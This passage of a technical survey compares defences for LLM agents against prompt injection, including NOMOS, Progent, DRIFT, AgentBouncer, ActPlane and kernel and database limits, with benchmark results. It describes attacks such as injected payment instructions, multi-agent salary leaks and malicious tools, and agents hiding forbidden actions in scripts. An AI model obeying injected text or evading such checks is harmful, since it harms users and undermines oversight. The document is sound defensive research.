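Yu and colleagues first tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers deal with an agent that has to follow a written policy. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because using the gate's own rules would have biased the results in its favor. With the gate, the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The 66.3% figure uses a strict reading of the policy, under which every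 change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the airline rate without the gate was 36.8%.

An agent can avoid violations by doing very little, and the airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it. But it completed 47.6% of tasks with the gate and 39.2% without it, although that difference could be chance. For retail, the number of changes and the task success rate stayed about the same.

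The second benchmark, AgentDojo, injects instructions into the data that an agent reads. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility here is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when no attack is present.

| AgentDojo suite | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Utility, no gate | Utility, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
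| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The banking results support the argument from determinism more strongly than the attacks' zero success rate alone would suggest. The agent still tried to make the attacker's call in 42% of the test attacks, and the gate refused it every time. When Yu and colleagues kept the same rules but switched the agent to a model from another family, it tried in 41% of attacks, and the gate again refused every call.

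In the Slack result, the gate blocked most of the useful work along with the attacks. The main rules there test provenance, the record of where a value came from, and they stop the agent from messaging a person or opening a link that the user has not named. But Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it has yet to find, such as an article posted by a colleague, and a provenance rule cannot distinguish that from an injection.

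AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own. They revised the banking policy after seeing it interfere with legitimate tasks, and they designed parts of the system with the other three suites in mind. The τ²-bench policies came with the benchmark, so those results are more independent.

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks, with a language model writing a new policy for each task. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time and utility fell to 62.5%. (Shi and colleagues had reported no successful attacks with hand-written rules, but those rules are not public.) Most of the successful attacks occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient. A policy based on the request could not require a particular account number, whereas the fixed rule accepted only recipients that the user had named or already paid. In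 one of the two tasks, however, the genuine account number appeared only in the bill, so the fixed rule also blocked the legitimate payment. With only 16 tasks, the difference in utility between the systems could be due to chance.

The gate took about 3 microseconds per call. Another guard from the same paper asks a language model to read the conversation before each change. It did about as well as the gate on airline tasks, but it needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21 to 37 seconds.

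### What NOMOS does not verify

The deadlock checks test each rule separately, so they can miss a deadlock between two rules when each restricts the tool needed to satisfy the other.

NOMOS also can't establish that a condition matches the policy's meaning. The airline's basic economy rule blocked some cabin upgrades that the full policy allows. In the travel suite, the policy permitted only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. The user had asked the agent to send an email, so the rule allowed an injected event.

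Finally, the compiler can miss a clause, which then goes unenforced. The compiler drew rules from six of the eight sections of the airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections of the shop's. More than half of the remaining violations in the retail tests fell under two clauses it had missed. A person has to compare the rules with the policy to find these gaps, though the sentence attached to each rule makes this easier.

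### Separate roles, combined power

Separate permissions are attractive when several agents work together. If a hidden instruction hijacks the analyst agent, that agent still can't email data out, because only the reporter agent has an email tool. A company that gave one agent both sets of tools would lose this protection.

The protection works only if the two agents can't communicate, but the company presumably has both so that the analyst can pass its findings to the reporter. A hijacked analyst could then query the payroll table, which its pattern permits, and ask the reporter to send the result to a colleague. The address matches the reporter's pattern, and the policy doesn't restrict the message body. Each call follows the rules for its role, but the salaries still reach someone who should not see them.

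The same thing can happen inside a single agent. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later to publish the project. The file contains a secret key, which the agent publishes with everything else. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. They think a fixed global policy can prevent such leaks only through blanket limits, such as cutting off the network, which users will soon turn off.

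One response is to look for dangerous combinations before deployment. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes an analysis that treats an agent's power as everything it can do itself plus everything that agents under its influence can do. It starts by arranging the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1 and so on. The distance between actions a and b on two different resources is

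d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for the more sensitive of the two. If the payroll table belongs to Finance and the mail server to Communications, only the company as a whole contains both, so D = 0. With a multiplier of 1.75 for payroll, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. If both belonged to Finance, D would be 1 and the distance about 0.22.

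The analysis then draws a graph of the agents. Two agents can influence each other if they can exchange messages, and one can influence another if it can write to something the other reads. The analysis draws an arrow when the largest distance between the two agents' relevant actions reaches a threshold the company has chosen. Parisel uses a threshold of about 0.22 in an example, which would link the analyst and the reporter.

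The system must meet three conditions to pass. The actions that each agent can reach, directly or through others, must lie within a maximum distance. The company must have approved every arrow. And no chain of influence may undermine an approval or join areas that the company wants to keep apart. For example, an agent that requests a software release must not be able to influence the agent that approves it. With Parisel's maximum of 0.5, the analyst and the reporter fail the first condition. If a tighter query pattern kept the analyst out of payroll, and everything else the pair could reach had a multiplier of 1, the distance would be exactly 0.5 and they would pass. Limiting one agent's parameters can therefore reduce the power of a whole group of agents.

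Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company and reports no test on a real one. The method is cautious by design. It assumes that influence runs both ways along any message channel and ignores the order of events, so a large company might get many warnings about harmless pairs. It also depends on an accurate map of resources and approvals and assigns no distance between reading a resource and deleting it.

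### The confused deputy and delegation

Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988, after an incident with a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing file. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the billing file's name. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

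The compiler acted for both itself and the user, but it had no way to specify whose authority applied to which file. Hardy proposed that the user give the compiler permission to write to a file along with the file's name. The compiler would use that permission for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. A user without permission to change the billing file could not have given the compiler permission to write to it.

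The equivalent for agents is that a caller delegates no more than its own rights. If C is the caller's policy and R is the policy of the role it calls, the second agent may make only the tool calls that both policies allow, A(C) ∩ A(R). In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the read-only limit would have applied to the finance agent too, so it could not have paid.

This rule is too strict if applied directly to the analyst and the reporter. They have no permitted calls in common, so the reporter could never send anything for the analyst. The company can instead treat the human user as the caller and allow each agent only the calls that both the user's rights and the agent's role permit. The agents then can't exceed the user's authority, so the reporter can't email anyone the user couldn't. But a user in human resources may be allowed to read payroll and email colleagues, and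 two agents working for her could still send salaries to the wrong colleague. Preventing that leak also requires a limit on where payroll data may go.

### Bounded damage

Fixed rules for each role limit how much harm an agent can do, but they don't stop a permitted call that is a bad idea. In the NOMOS banking tests, the rules allowed payments to anyone the customer had paid before. With the second model, injected instructions led the agent to make such payments in 11 of 140 attacks, for a total of $41,250, none of which the customer had requested. Four of the payments, for $10,000 each, were made during a task in which the customer had only asked a question. The attackers received nothing because their accounts were not on the list of known recipients.

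## The case for rules written for each task

An analyst agent asked for total sales by region needs one query on one table. Its role permits any SELECT query, including one that reads salaries, because the next user may want something else. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy broad enough for all of an agent's tasks can't stop attacks on any one of them, while restricting the policy to what one task needs blocks the others. In their example, an agent needs to send email to give Alice an update but not to summarize unread messages. They conclude that the user's request should determine which tools are permitted and what limits apply to their parameters.

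*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) presents roles as a compromise. Permissions for each task were always the ideal, but nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every new task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the permissions as it assigns the work. In *ToolFence* (2026), a language model works out the permissions before the agent reads any outside content, and it must find evidence in the user's request for every permission to change something. *ClawGuard* (2026) has a model list the files, network addresses and tools that the task needs. If the model is unsure whether the task needs an action, it is instructed to let the user decide.

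### How Progent writes and revises a policy

Progent uses the allow and forbid rules described earlier, but a language model writes them in four steps:

1. Before the agent acts, the model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It leaves out irrelevant tools and sets limits on the parameters of the rest.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the call might have produced information that justifies changing the policy. It sees the call but not the result, so instructions hidden in the result can't affect this decision.
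3. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, P′.
4. A solver compares P′ with the current policy, P. If P′ permits nothing new, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

Shi and colleagues' Slack summary example, described earlier, begins with a user who asks the agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" requires. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email calls for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the Slack account and post to it. These additions need approval. The lookup returns the user's Slack name, `alice`, and the model limits posts to that name. This restriction needs no approval. The agent then reads the recent emails, including one with an injected instruction to forward the inbox. If the model follows that instruction and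 proposes adding `send_email`, the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

In this example, the legitimate request for more tools and the malicious one both arrive by email. The solver can't distinguish them and only ensures that neither takes effect without approval.

### Narrowings and expansions

The comparison uses A(P), the set of calls that policy P permits. P′ is a narrowing of P if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), which includes the case where the two sets are equal. It is an expansion if P′ permits any call that P refuses:

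A(P′) ⊈ A(P)

Much as in Cedar's comparison of two policy versions, Progent writes a formula Φ for each tool in each policy, true of exactly the parameter values that the policy permits. The solver then searches for values v that satisfy

Φ_P′(v) ∧ ¬Φ_P(v)

in other words, for a call that the new policy permits and the old one refuses. If it proves that no such call exists for any tool, the update is a narrowing.

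Suppose the reporter's current rule accepts any recipient that matches `[a-z.]+@example\.com`. The user asks it to send a summary to the sales manager, and a lookup shows this is Jo Lee. The model then proposes a new pattern, `jo\.lee@example\.com`. Every address that matches the new pattern also matches the old one, so the update is a narrowing. If the model instead proposes `[a-z.]+@[a-z]+\.com`, the solver can produce `sam@partner.com`, which only the new pattern accepts, so the update is an expansion.

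Suppose the current rule accepts only Jo Lee, and the model proposes a rule that accepts only `sam.roy@example.com`. Each policy permits one recipient, and neither permits the other's. The formal definition counts this change as an expansion because Sam Roy is new. That is the right result, since an attacker who wants to redirect a message needs this kind of swap. Elsewhere, Shi and colleagues loosely describe an expansion as a policy that permits a strictly larger set of calls. An implementation based on that wording could miss the swap.

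The solver can settle such questions because a regular expression, in the strict sense, is built only from characters, alternatives, sequences and repetition. A program can turn any such pattern into a machine with a finite number of states that reads a string one character at a time. It can then combine the machines for the old and new patterns into a third, which accepts exactly the strings that the new pattern accepts and the old one rejects. Finally, it checks whether the third machine accepts any string at all. This check always ends because the number of states is finite.

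Many programming languages also offer back-references, which require one part of a string to repeat the text that an earlier part of the pattern matched. A machine with a fixed number of states can't store a passage of unlimited length, and no algorithm can decide containment for every pattern with back-references. Shi and colleagues call their comparison decidable without discussing this feature. A policy that relies on the comparison should therefore leave out back-references, and if the solver returns no answer, the system should treat the update as an expansion.

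The check gives Progent a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

The guarantee doesn't cover the first policy, which may already permit too much.

### Progent on AgentDojo and ASB

AgentDojo, which Yu and colleagues also used, has four suites with 97 user tasks and 629 attack tests in total. The agent's tool calls change a simulated environment. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten kinds of agent with five attack templates, but its tasks take only one step.

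In the main tests, Shi and colleagues used gpt-4o as both the agent and the policy writer and approved every expansion automatically. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent doesn't try to stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions.

| Benchmark | Rules in force | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
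| AgentDojo | First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | First policy and all updates | 1.0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Written by the model | 3.9% |
| ASB | Written by hand | 0% |

Utility stayed close to the undefended level on both benchmarks. The first policy was mostly sufficient on AgentDojo, where many requests state a clear goal. About 6% of policy updates expanded the policy.

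Because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion in their main tests, the solver's verdicts blocked nothing. So the 1.0% figure measures how well gpt-4o writes rules, and the guarantee contributed nothing to it. When they refused every expansion instead, attack success fell slightly further.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. People who write the rules by hand could add that knowledge.

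The results held when other models wrote the policies, with attack success on AgentDojo staying below 5%. Progent also helped agents that already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

A simpler defence, the tool filter, asks a model which tools a task needs and removes the others, but sets no limits on parameters. Shi and colleagues found that it let more attacks succeed and reduced utility more than Progent did. If a user wants to pay a bill, removing the payment tool makes the task fail, but keeping it allows an injected instruction to direct a payment to anyone. A rule limiting who can be paid avoids that choice. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the same filter with gpt-4o in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. Averaged over the four AgentDojo suites, attacks succeeded 8.9% of the time and utility fell from 83.8%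 to 71.2%. Attacks succeeded most often in the banking suite, at 15.3%.

### DRIFT and AgentSandbox

DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also derives its rules from the request, but it fixes the expected order of the tools as well as their parameters. A planner first writes the sequence of calls and a checklist of parameter values for each. When the agent departs from the plan, a validator allows the call if it only reads data. If the call would change something or contact someone, a model judges whether it fits the user's intention, and if it does not, DRIFT asks the user. Before tool results enter the agent's memory, an isolator removes any instructions in them that conflict with the request.

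Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a gpt-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo:

| Parts in use | Attack success | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.67% | 63.55% |
| Planner | 2.14% | 43.22% |
| Planner and validator | 5.41% | 58.48% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 1.35% | 57.29% |

The planner alone blocked most attacks but also a third of the useful work. Its rules worked for tasks of one or two steps but failed on many longer ones, where the agent has to react to what it finds. Adding the validator restored most of the lost work but let more attacks through, because a model again decided which exceptions to allow. Shi and colleagues object that DRIFT has no solver to catch the validator's mistakes. Li and colleagues object that Progent leaves injected text in the agent's memory, where it can later mislead the agent or the policy writer.

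In the DRIFT team's tests with gpt-4o-mini, Progent allowed 9.4% of attacks on AgentDojo and 15.8% on ASB, much more than Shi and colleagues reported with gpt-4o. The smaller model may explain part of the gap, but the figures also come from a rival team. Both systems take more computation to run than fixed rules. On AgentDojo without attacks, DRIFT used about 2.9 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the undefended agent, and Progent about 3.2 times as many.

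AgentSandbox, the design that Zhang and colleagues propose, limits the information an agent has as well as its actions. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never contacts outside services. For each task it creates a temporary agent, which receives only the data the task needs and disappears afterwards, along with any injected instructions it has read. Filters check the temporary agent's messages in both directions. With gpt-4o, average attack success over the four AgentDojo suites fell from about 44% to 4.3%, and utility was 82.0%, against 83.8% without a defence. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives 58.84% as the undefended attack rate, but according to their own per-suite results, that number is the average utility under attack.)

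### Replaying the same call under different permissions

An attack success rate depends on both the call the model makes and how the system responds to it. Models make different calls from run to run, so if a test reruns the agent under each policy, differences in the results partly reflect differences in the calls. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoided this by recording each call once and submitting the identical call under different permissions.

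The experiment used 128 hand-written scenarios, combining four kinds of tool (files, calendar, email and payments) with four attack goals and eight variants of each combination. Five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters attempted every scenario ten times. In each run, the model fetched content containing an injected instruction and then proposed its next call. The test program recorded that call and submitted it under four sets of permissions, restoring the service to the same state each time. After a refusal, the model had one chance to do something else.

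One credential allowed every action on every resource. The other three setups allowed only the actions and resources that the task needed. One of them wrote these limits into a signed token, another also made the sender prove that it held a private key, and the last left the decision to Open Policy Agent, the policy engine mentioned earlier. All three gave the same result:

| Model | Calls chosen outside the task | Carried out with broad credential | Carried out with task limits |
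|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

Each model made nearly 1,280 valid choices after reading the injected text. With the broad credential, harmful calls went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of them. Another 405 calls outside the task failed even with the broad credential, so those failures can't be credited to the task limits. The limits refused none of the calls that the task permitted. After a refusal, 54% to 100% of the models' next steps were safe, depending on the model and setup. However, "safe" includes doing nothing, and Hagverdiyev didn't measure whether the models finished their tasks.

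Hagverdiyev points out that zero is the expected result when a service correctly enforces limits on actions and resources. The researcher supplied those limits, so the experiment shows what correct task rules do but does not show whether a model can write them. The same design estimated the difference between broad and limited permissions no more precisely than fresh runs would have, because the outcome under task limits never varied.

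A small follow-up used six AgentDojo tasks and Llama 3.2 3B. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with task limits. The model completed the user's task in 5 runs with broad permissions and 6 with task limits. This is weak evidence because the model could rarely do the tasks and many runs never reached the injected text. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, which the limits allowed because they specified which payments it could make but not how many.

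### When the policy writer is a model

Shi and colleagues defend using one model to write the rules that guard another, even though the rule-writing model can make mistakes and fall for injected text. They argue that it sees only trusted text when it drafts the first policy, and that ordinary code decides whether to allow each call. If injected text later misleads the rule-writing model, the solver will flag any new permission it proposes.

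This answer deals with manipulation better than with mistakes. The solver won't catch a first policy that permits too much, because it compares each update only with the previous policy, not with the user's request. The low attack rates suggest that such errors were uncommon on AgentDojo, but those tests used standard attacks on a public benchmark. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against attacks that adapt in response to failures. On a gpt-4o-mini agent, the adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% with no defence.

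### Vague requests and unexpected steps

A rule written for a task can only be as precise as the user's request. The bill-payment requests that caused trouble for Progent in the NOMOS tests didn't specify a recipient, and "do everything on my to-do list" doesn't specify an action. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated request could also lead the policy writer to grant more than the user intended.

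Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo tasks by how much the user's request left unspecified. Against an undefended gpt-4o-mini agent, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request named no action, and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time on the two more precise kinds of request. With Progent or DRIFT, it succeeded at most 11% of the time on each kind. When a request named no action, these systems often permitted only tools that read data, so an injected instruction to change something failed.

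The same caution can block the user's own task. Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered utility on AgentDojo by up to 7 percentage points, while DRIFT lowered it by 18 points with gpt-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. One remedy is to ask the user for more detail. Hagverdiyev cites results for PAuth, which derives limits from the user's request and tracks where values came from. Without asking for permission, PAuth could authorize 71 of 100 tasks as users first worded them, and all 100 after someone made the requests more precise.

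AgentDojo also makes planning easy. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it discovers. All 60 tasks in the paper's own benchmark require this, and they average 7 steps and 33 tools, compared with about 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. The table shows the share of the 60 tasks that each agent completed without attacks.

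| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

Progent kept attack success below 2% with these models, but largely by preventing the agents from working. Li, Wen and colleagues found that its policy writer struggled to assign permissions among so many tools, and that its errors accumulated until they blocked almost every useful tool. Three members of their group also developed DRIFT, and they cite a version of Progent that Shi and colleagues have since revised. A fair retest might therefore narrow the gap. But the revised version still needs approval for each step that the first policy didn't cover, and open-ended tasks involve many such steps. The 6% share of expansions on AgentDojo probably understates how often these users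 would have to decide.

### Approving too readily

Someone who sees frequent permission requests may start to accept them all. Shi and colleagues reply that Progent asks only about expansions of an agent's permissions, and that an organization can reduce requests further, for example by automatically approving new access to trusted local data.

Shi and colleagues also tested what happens when the user approves every expansion the model proposes. The attacker in this test knew about the policy writer and planted text designed to make it permit the attack. The researchers tried three such methods, one of which automatically searched for effective wording. Attack success rose only slightly. Because the user refused nothing, this result depended on the model rarely proposing the permissions the attacker wanted.

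At the other extreme, Shi and colleagues simulated a careful reviewer who checked the first policy and every expansion. This reviewer never approved a rule allowing payments to anyone and always rejected an attacker's address. With this reviewer, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Real users presumably fall between these two extremes, but neither test measured how they behave. The test of user mistakes covered only careless approval. Shi and colleagues name ambiguous requests as another mistake that can make a policy too broad, but they didn't test those separately.

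### Tidy parameters

Benchmark tools suit this method unusually well. AgentDojo's payment tool has a separate parameter for the recipient, so a rule can require a specific account number. A shell tool usually has a single parameter that contains a whole command, and that command may start other programs. To write a rule for "fix the failing test", a model would have to predict which commands the agent will need and write a pattern that allows them without also allowing harmful ones.

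In Shi and colleagues' test with the coding agent OpenHands, Progent reduced attack success to around 1%. But they gave the agent AgentDojo's tasks and tools through tool servers, so the result doesn't show how well Progent would control the agent's shell.

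## The case for limits in the operating system and the database

When a coding agent runs a test suite, the harness receives one short command, but that command may start dozens of programs, any of which can open files or contact a server. Supporters of lower-level limits argue that a policy should restrict those effects directly. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, and a query has to go through the database to change a row, so a limit at either point also covers routes that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

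Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, make this argument by comparing agents with ordinary computers. An operating system has to stay secure even when a user is tricked into running a malicious program. They treat the model like that user and conclude that an agent's protections must hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. In the four agents they studied, the code that restricts file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes untrusted input. A kernel avoids this problem because it runs with more privileges than the programs it restricts.

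### Landlock, network namespaces and database grants

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files without an administrator's help. A harness could use it on the analyst's file tool as follows:

1. The harness starts a separate process for the tool. That process lists the kinds of access it wants Landlock to control, such as reading, writing and executing files.
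2. The process adds rules, each of which pairs a folder or file with the kinds of access allowed there. A rule for a folder covers everything inside it.
3. The process gives up the ability to gain new privileges and asks the kernel to apply the rules to it.
4. The process runs the tool. Every program that the tool starts inherits the rules, and none of them can remove a rule.

From then on, the kernel refuses any access of the listed kinds that no rule allows. In simplified notation, the analyst's rule set would be:

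```text
control:  read files, list folders, write, create, delete, execute
allow under /company/reports:  read files, list folders
allow under /usr:              read files, list folders, execute
```

The last line lets the tool load ordinary programs and libraries. A real tool might need a few more folders.

A network namespace is a separate copy of the system's network connections and routes. A new one contains only a loopback interface, which programs inside it can use to reach each other. A process that starts there therefore has no route to the internet or the office network. The harness can leave one way out, such as a socket file for a database on the same machine.

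The database needs its own limit, which takes the form of an account for the agent:

```sql
CREATE ROLE analyst_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON sales, products TO analyst_agent;
```

When a query arrives, the database identifies which tables the query uses and checks the account's rights to each. The PostgreSQL database can also limit an account to particular columns or rows.

These limits give different results from the analyst's two patterns:

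| What the analyst tries to do | Patterns on the call | Kernel and database |
|---|---|---|
| Read `reports/q3.csv` | Permitted | Permitted |
| Read `reports/notes.txt` | Refused | Permitted |
| Read a .csv name in `reports/` that is a symbolic link to the payroll file | Permitted | Refused |
| Total sales by region with a query that begins with WITH | Refused | Permitted |
| Select salaries from the payroll table | Permitted | Refused |
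| Delete old sales records | Refused | Refused |

The file rule now prevents the tool and any program it starts from opening a file through a path outside the allowed folders. The kernel follows symbolic links before it applies Landlock's rules, so a link inside an allowed folder doesn't give access to a file outside it. Landlock can't restrict files by extension, so to keep the .csv condition, the company would have to store only .csv files in that folder or also keep the pattern.

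The query rule now guarantees that the account can read only the two tables, however the agent words its query. The same limits apply to a second statement after a semicolon, so the pattern that blocks semicolons becomes unnecessary. The main exception is a stored function that runs with its owner's rights, so an administrator has to control which functions the account may run. The grant also allows the agent to read both tables in full, even if the user asked for only one total.

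### What earlier system-call monitors got wrong

Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, and researchers have long tried to secure programs by intercepting those calls. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) give the example of a web browser that used a program called Ghostscript to display PostScript documents. Ghostscript let documents read and write other files and start new processes, so viewing a stranger's document was risky.

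*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) draws lessons from several rounds of building a sandbox of this kind. One pitfall was replicating the operating system's behaviour incorrectly. When a program tries to open `q3.csv`, a monitor outside the kernel needs the program's working folder and the targets of any links to identify the file. If the monitor keeps its own record of these, the record becomes wrong as soon as the monitor misses a change or interprets a call differently from the kernel. The monitor can then approve one file while the kernel opens another.

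An accurate record can also go out of date between the check and the opening of the file, for example if another program replaces a link. Garfinkel proposed opening files without following any symbolic links, but this breaks programs that use links legitimately.

Newer designs put the check inside the kernel. Linux has hooks, called Linux Security Modules, at the points where it is about to carry out a sensitive operation, and Landlock uses them. *ContractWarden* (2026) describes a monitor that protects a small set of assets a person has chosen. It explains that small programs attached to these hooks can deny an operation before it proceeds. These programs can also store their records with the kernel's own objects instead of under numeric identifiers. The kernel reuses those numbers, so a record about a finished process could otherwise apply to an unrelated one.

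A regular expression on a path has a simple version of the same weakness, because it checks only the text of the path, while the kernel determines which file that path refers to.

### AgentBouncer: a model that rules on system calls

Kernel rules can be as hard to write as any others. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) argue that nobody can list in advance every file and address a software engineering agent will need. Their system uses a language model to decide the difficult cases while a tool is running.

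In the main example, an attacker supplies a tool called `validate_patch`. It checks a proposed code change, as described, and then silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The tool call looks harmless, so a check on its name and parameters would let it through. AgentBouncer blocks the request to delete the file and lets the rest of the tool's work continue.

AgentBouncer pauses each system call that involves files, programs, processes or the network, and goes through these steps:

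1. It looks for an earlier decision by the model on the same request in this task.
2. It checks a fixed profile of 60 permissions for routine requests, such as reading system libraries.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved everything in a folder that contains the file.
4. If none of these settles the matter, it gives the model the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It must refuse unsafe requests, and the less necessary a request seems, the surer it must be that the request is safe.

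Network requests need an extra component because the kernel handles a connection to an address and a port, and encryption usually hides the data sent over that connection. AgentBouncer therefore sends outside traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the model can read the full web address and the message.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four delivery methods to make 340 attacks on an agent that was fixing real software bugs. They compared AgentBouncer with several other defences. AgentSpec applies handwritten rules to tool calls. DRIFT, which they adapted for a shell tool, checks calls against a plan. AgentSentinel monitors system events and kills a process after it does something unsafe.

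| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| DRIFT | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer, fixed profile only | 0% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

AgentSpec's rules recognized most injected commands but missed nearly all attacks by malicious tools. One broad rule blocked every use of Python, which stopped many attacks but also a lot of ordinary work. AgentSentinel often acted too late, and 24 attacks took full effect even though it killed the process.

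The fixed profile blocked every attack but also stopped the agent from saving changes to the code. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. Unlike a coding agent's job, the analyst's job has such a pattern because it involves one folder and a few tables.

On average, AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task, and only 7.8 of them required the model. It added 47 seconds and $0.0036 in model costs to a task that otherwise took about a minute.

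Most of the 36 successful attacks involved a step that was not clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Others succeeded because the model had too little information. Its input shows which file a program is trying to write to but not what the program will write, and 5 of the 20 attacks that tried to add malicious code to a shell's startup file succeeded. Two attacks succeeded because an earlier approval covered too much.

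AgentBouncer lacks some of the benefits of fixed rules because a model that can make mistakes decides the hard cases. It never reads tool results, but an attacker can still influence the task description and the agent's stated reasons. Attacks that put text into the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, twice as often as the other attacks. Garfinkel's timing problem may also apply, because AgentBouncer makes its decisions in an ordinary process outside the kernel. A program could change a path in its memory after the monitor reads it, unless the monitor opens the file itself and passes the open file to the program. The test attacks targeted the development environment and not the monitor, so the results don't show whether AgentBouncer has this problem.

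### ActPlane: rules that follow the process tree

Some instructions depend on what happened earlier. "Run tests before committing" forbids a commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents and found 1,361 rules. About 16% required a record of earlier events or of where data had gone. Of the rules that a computer could check, 74% depended on details of the project or task, such as which command runs the tests.

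ActPlane has an agent translate such instructions into precise rules, which a program in the kernel then enforces. A rule applies to a process and all its descendants, so an agent cannot evade it by moving a forbidden action into a script. ActPlane tracks history by attaching labels to processes, files and network connections. For example, if a rule forbids sending payroll data over the network, a process that reads the payroll file receives a label, which passes to any program it starts and any file it writes. If a labelled process tries to open a connection, ActPlane blocks it.

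Each group of processes has a policy domain D, with the policy

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

Under ActPlane, an agent can add restrictions for itself or a sub-agent, but it cannot remove restrictions it inherited or change rules loaded before it started. When an action breaks a rule, ActPlane can block it, kill the process afterwards, or only warn the agent. It also gives a reason, such as "run the tests first", whereas an ordinary sandbox returns only a permission error.

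Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real projects on 190 recorded sequences of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. In some violations the agent made the forbidden call openly, while in others a script or an innocent-looking program took the forbidden action. A system succeeded if it let permitted work finish or if it caught a violation and the agent then complied. ActPlane succeeded in 75.8% of cases and regular expressions on tool calls in 45.3%. The two did about equally well on open violations, but the regular expressions caught almost nothing when an innocent-looking program hid the action.

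The explanations contributed much of this gain. Without them, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations, but its success rate fell to 53.7% because agents often did not correct themselves. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted sequences, mostly because a model had written rules that were too broad. The regular expressions, which a model also wrote, interfered with 28. Another model scored the results, and people who checked a sample agreed with its judgements.

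ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. It adds much less overhead than AgentBouncer because it uses no model to make decisions while a program runs.

### Where kernel limits fall short

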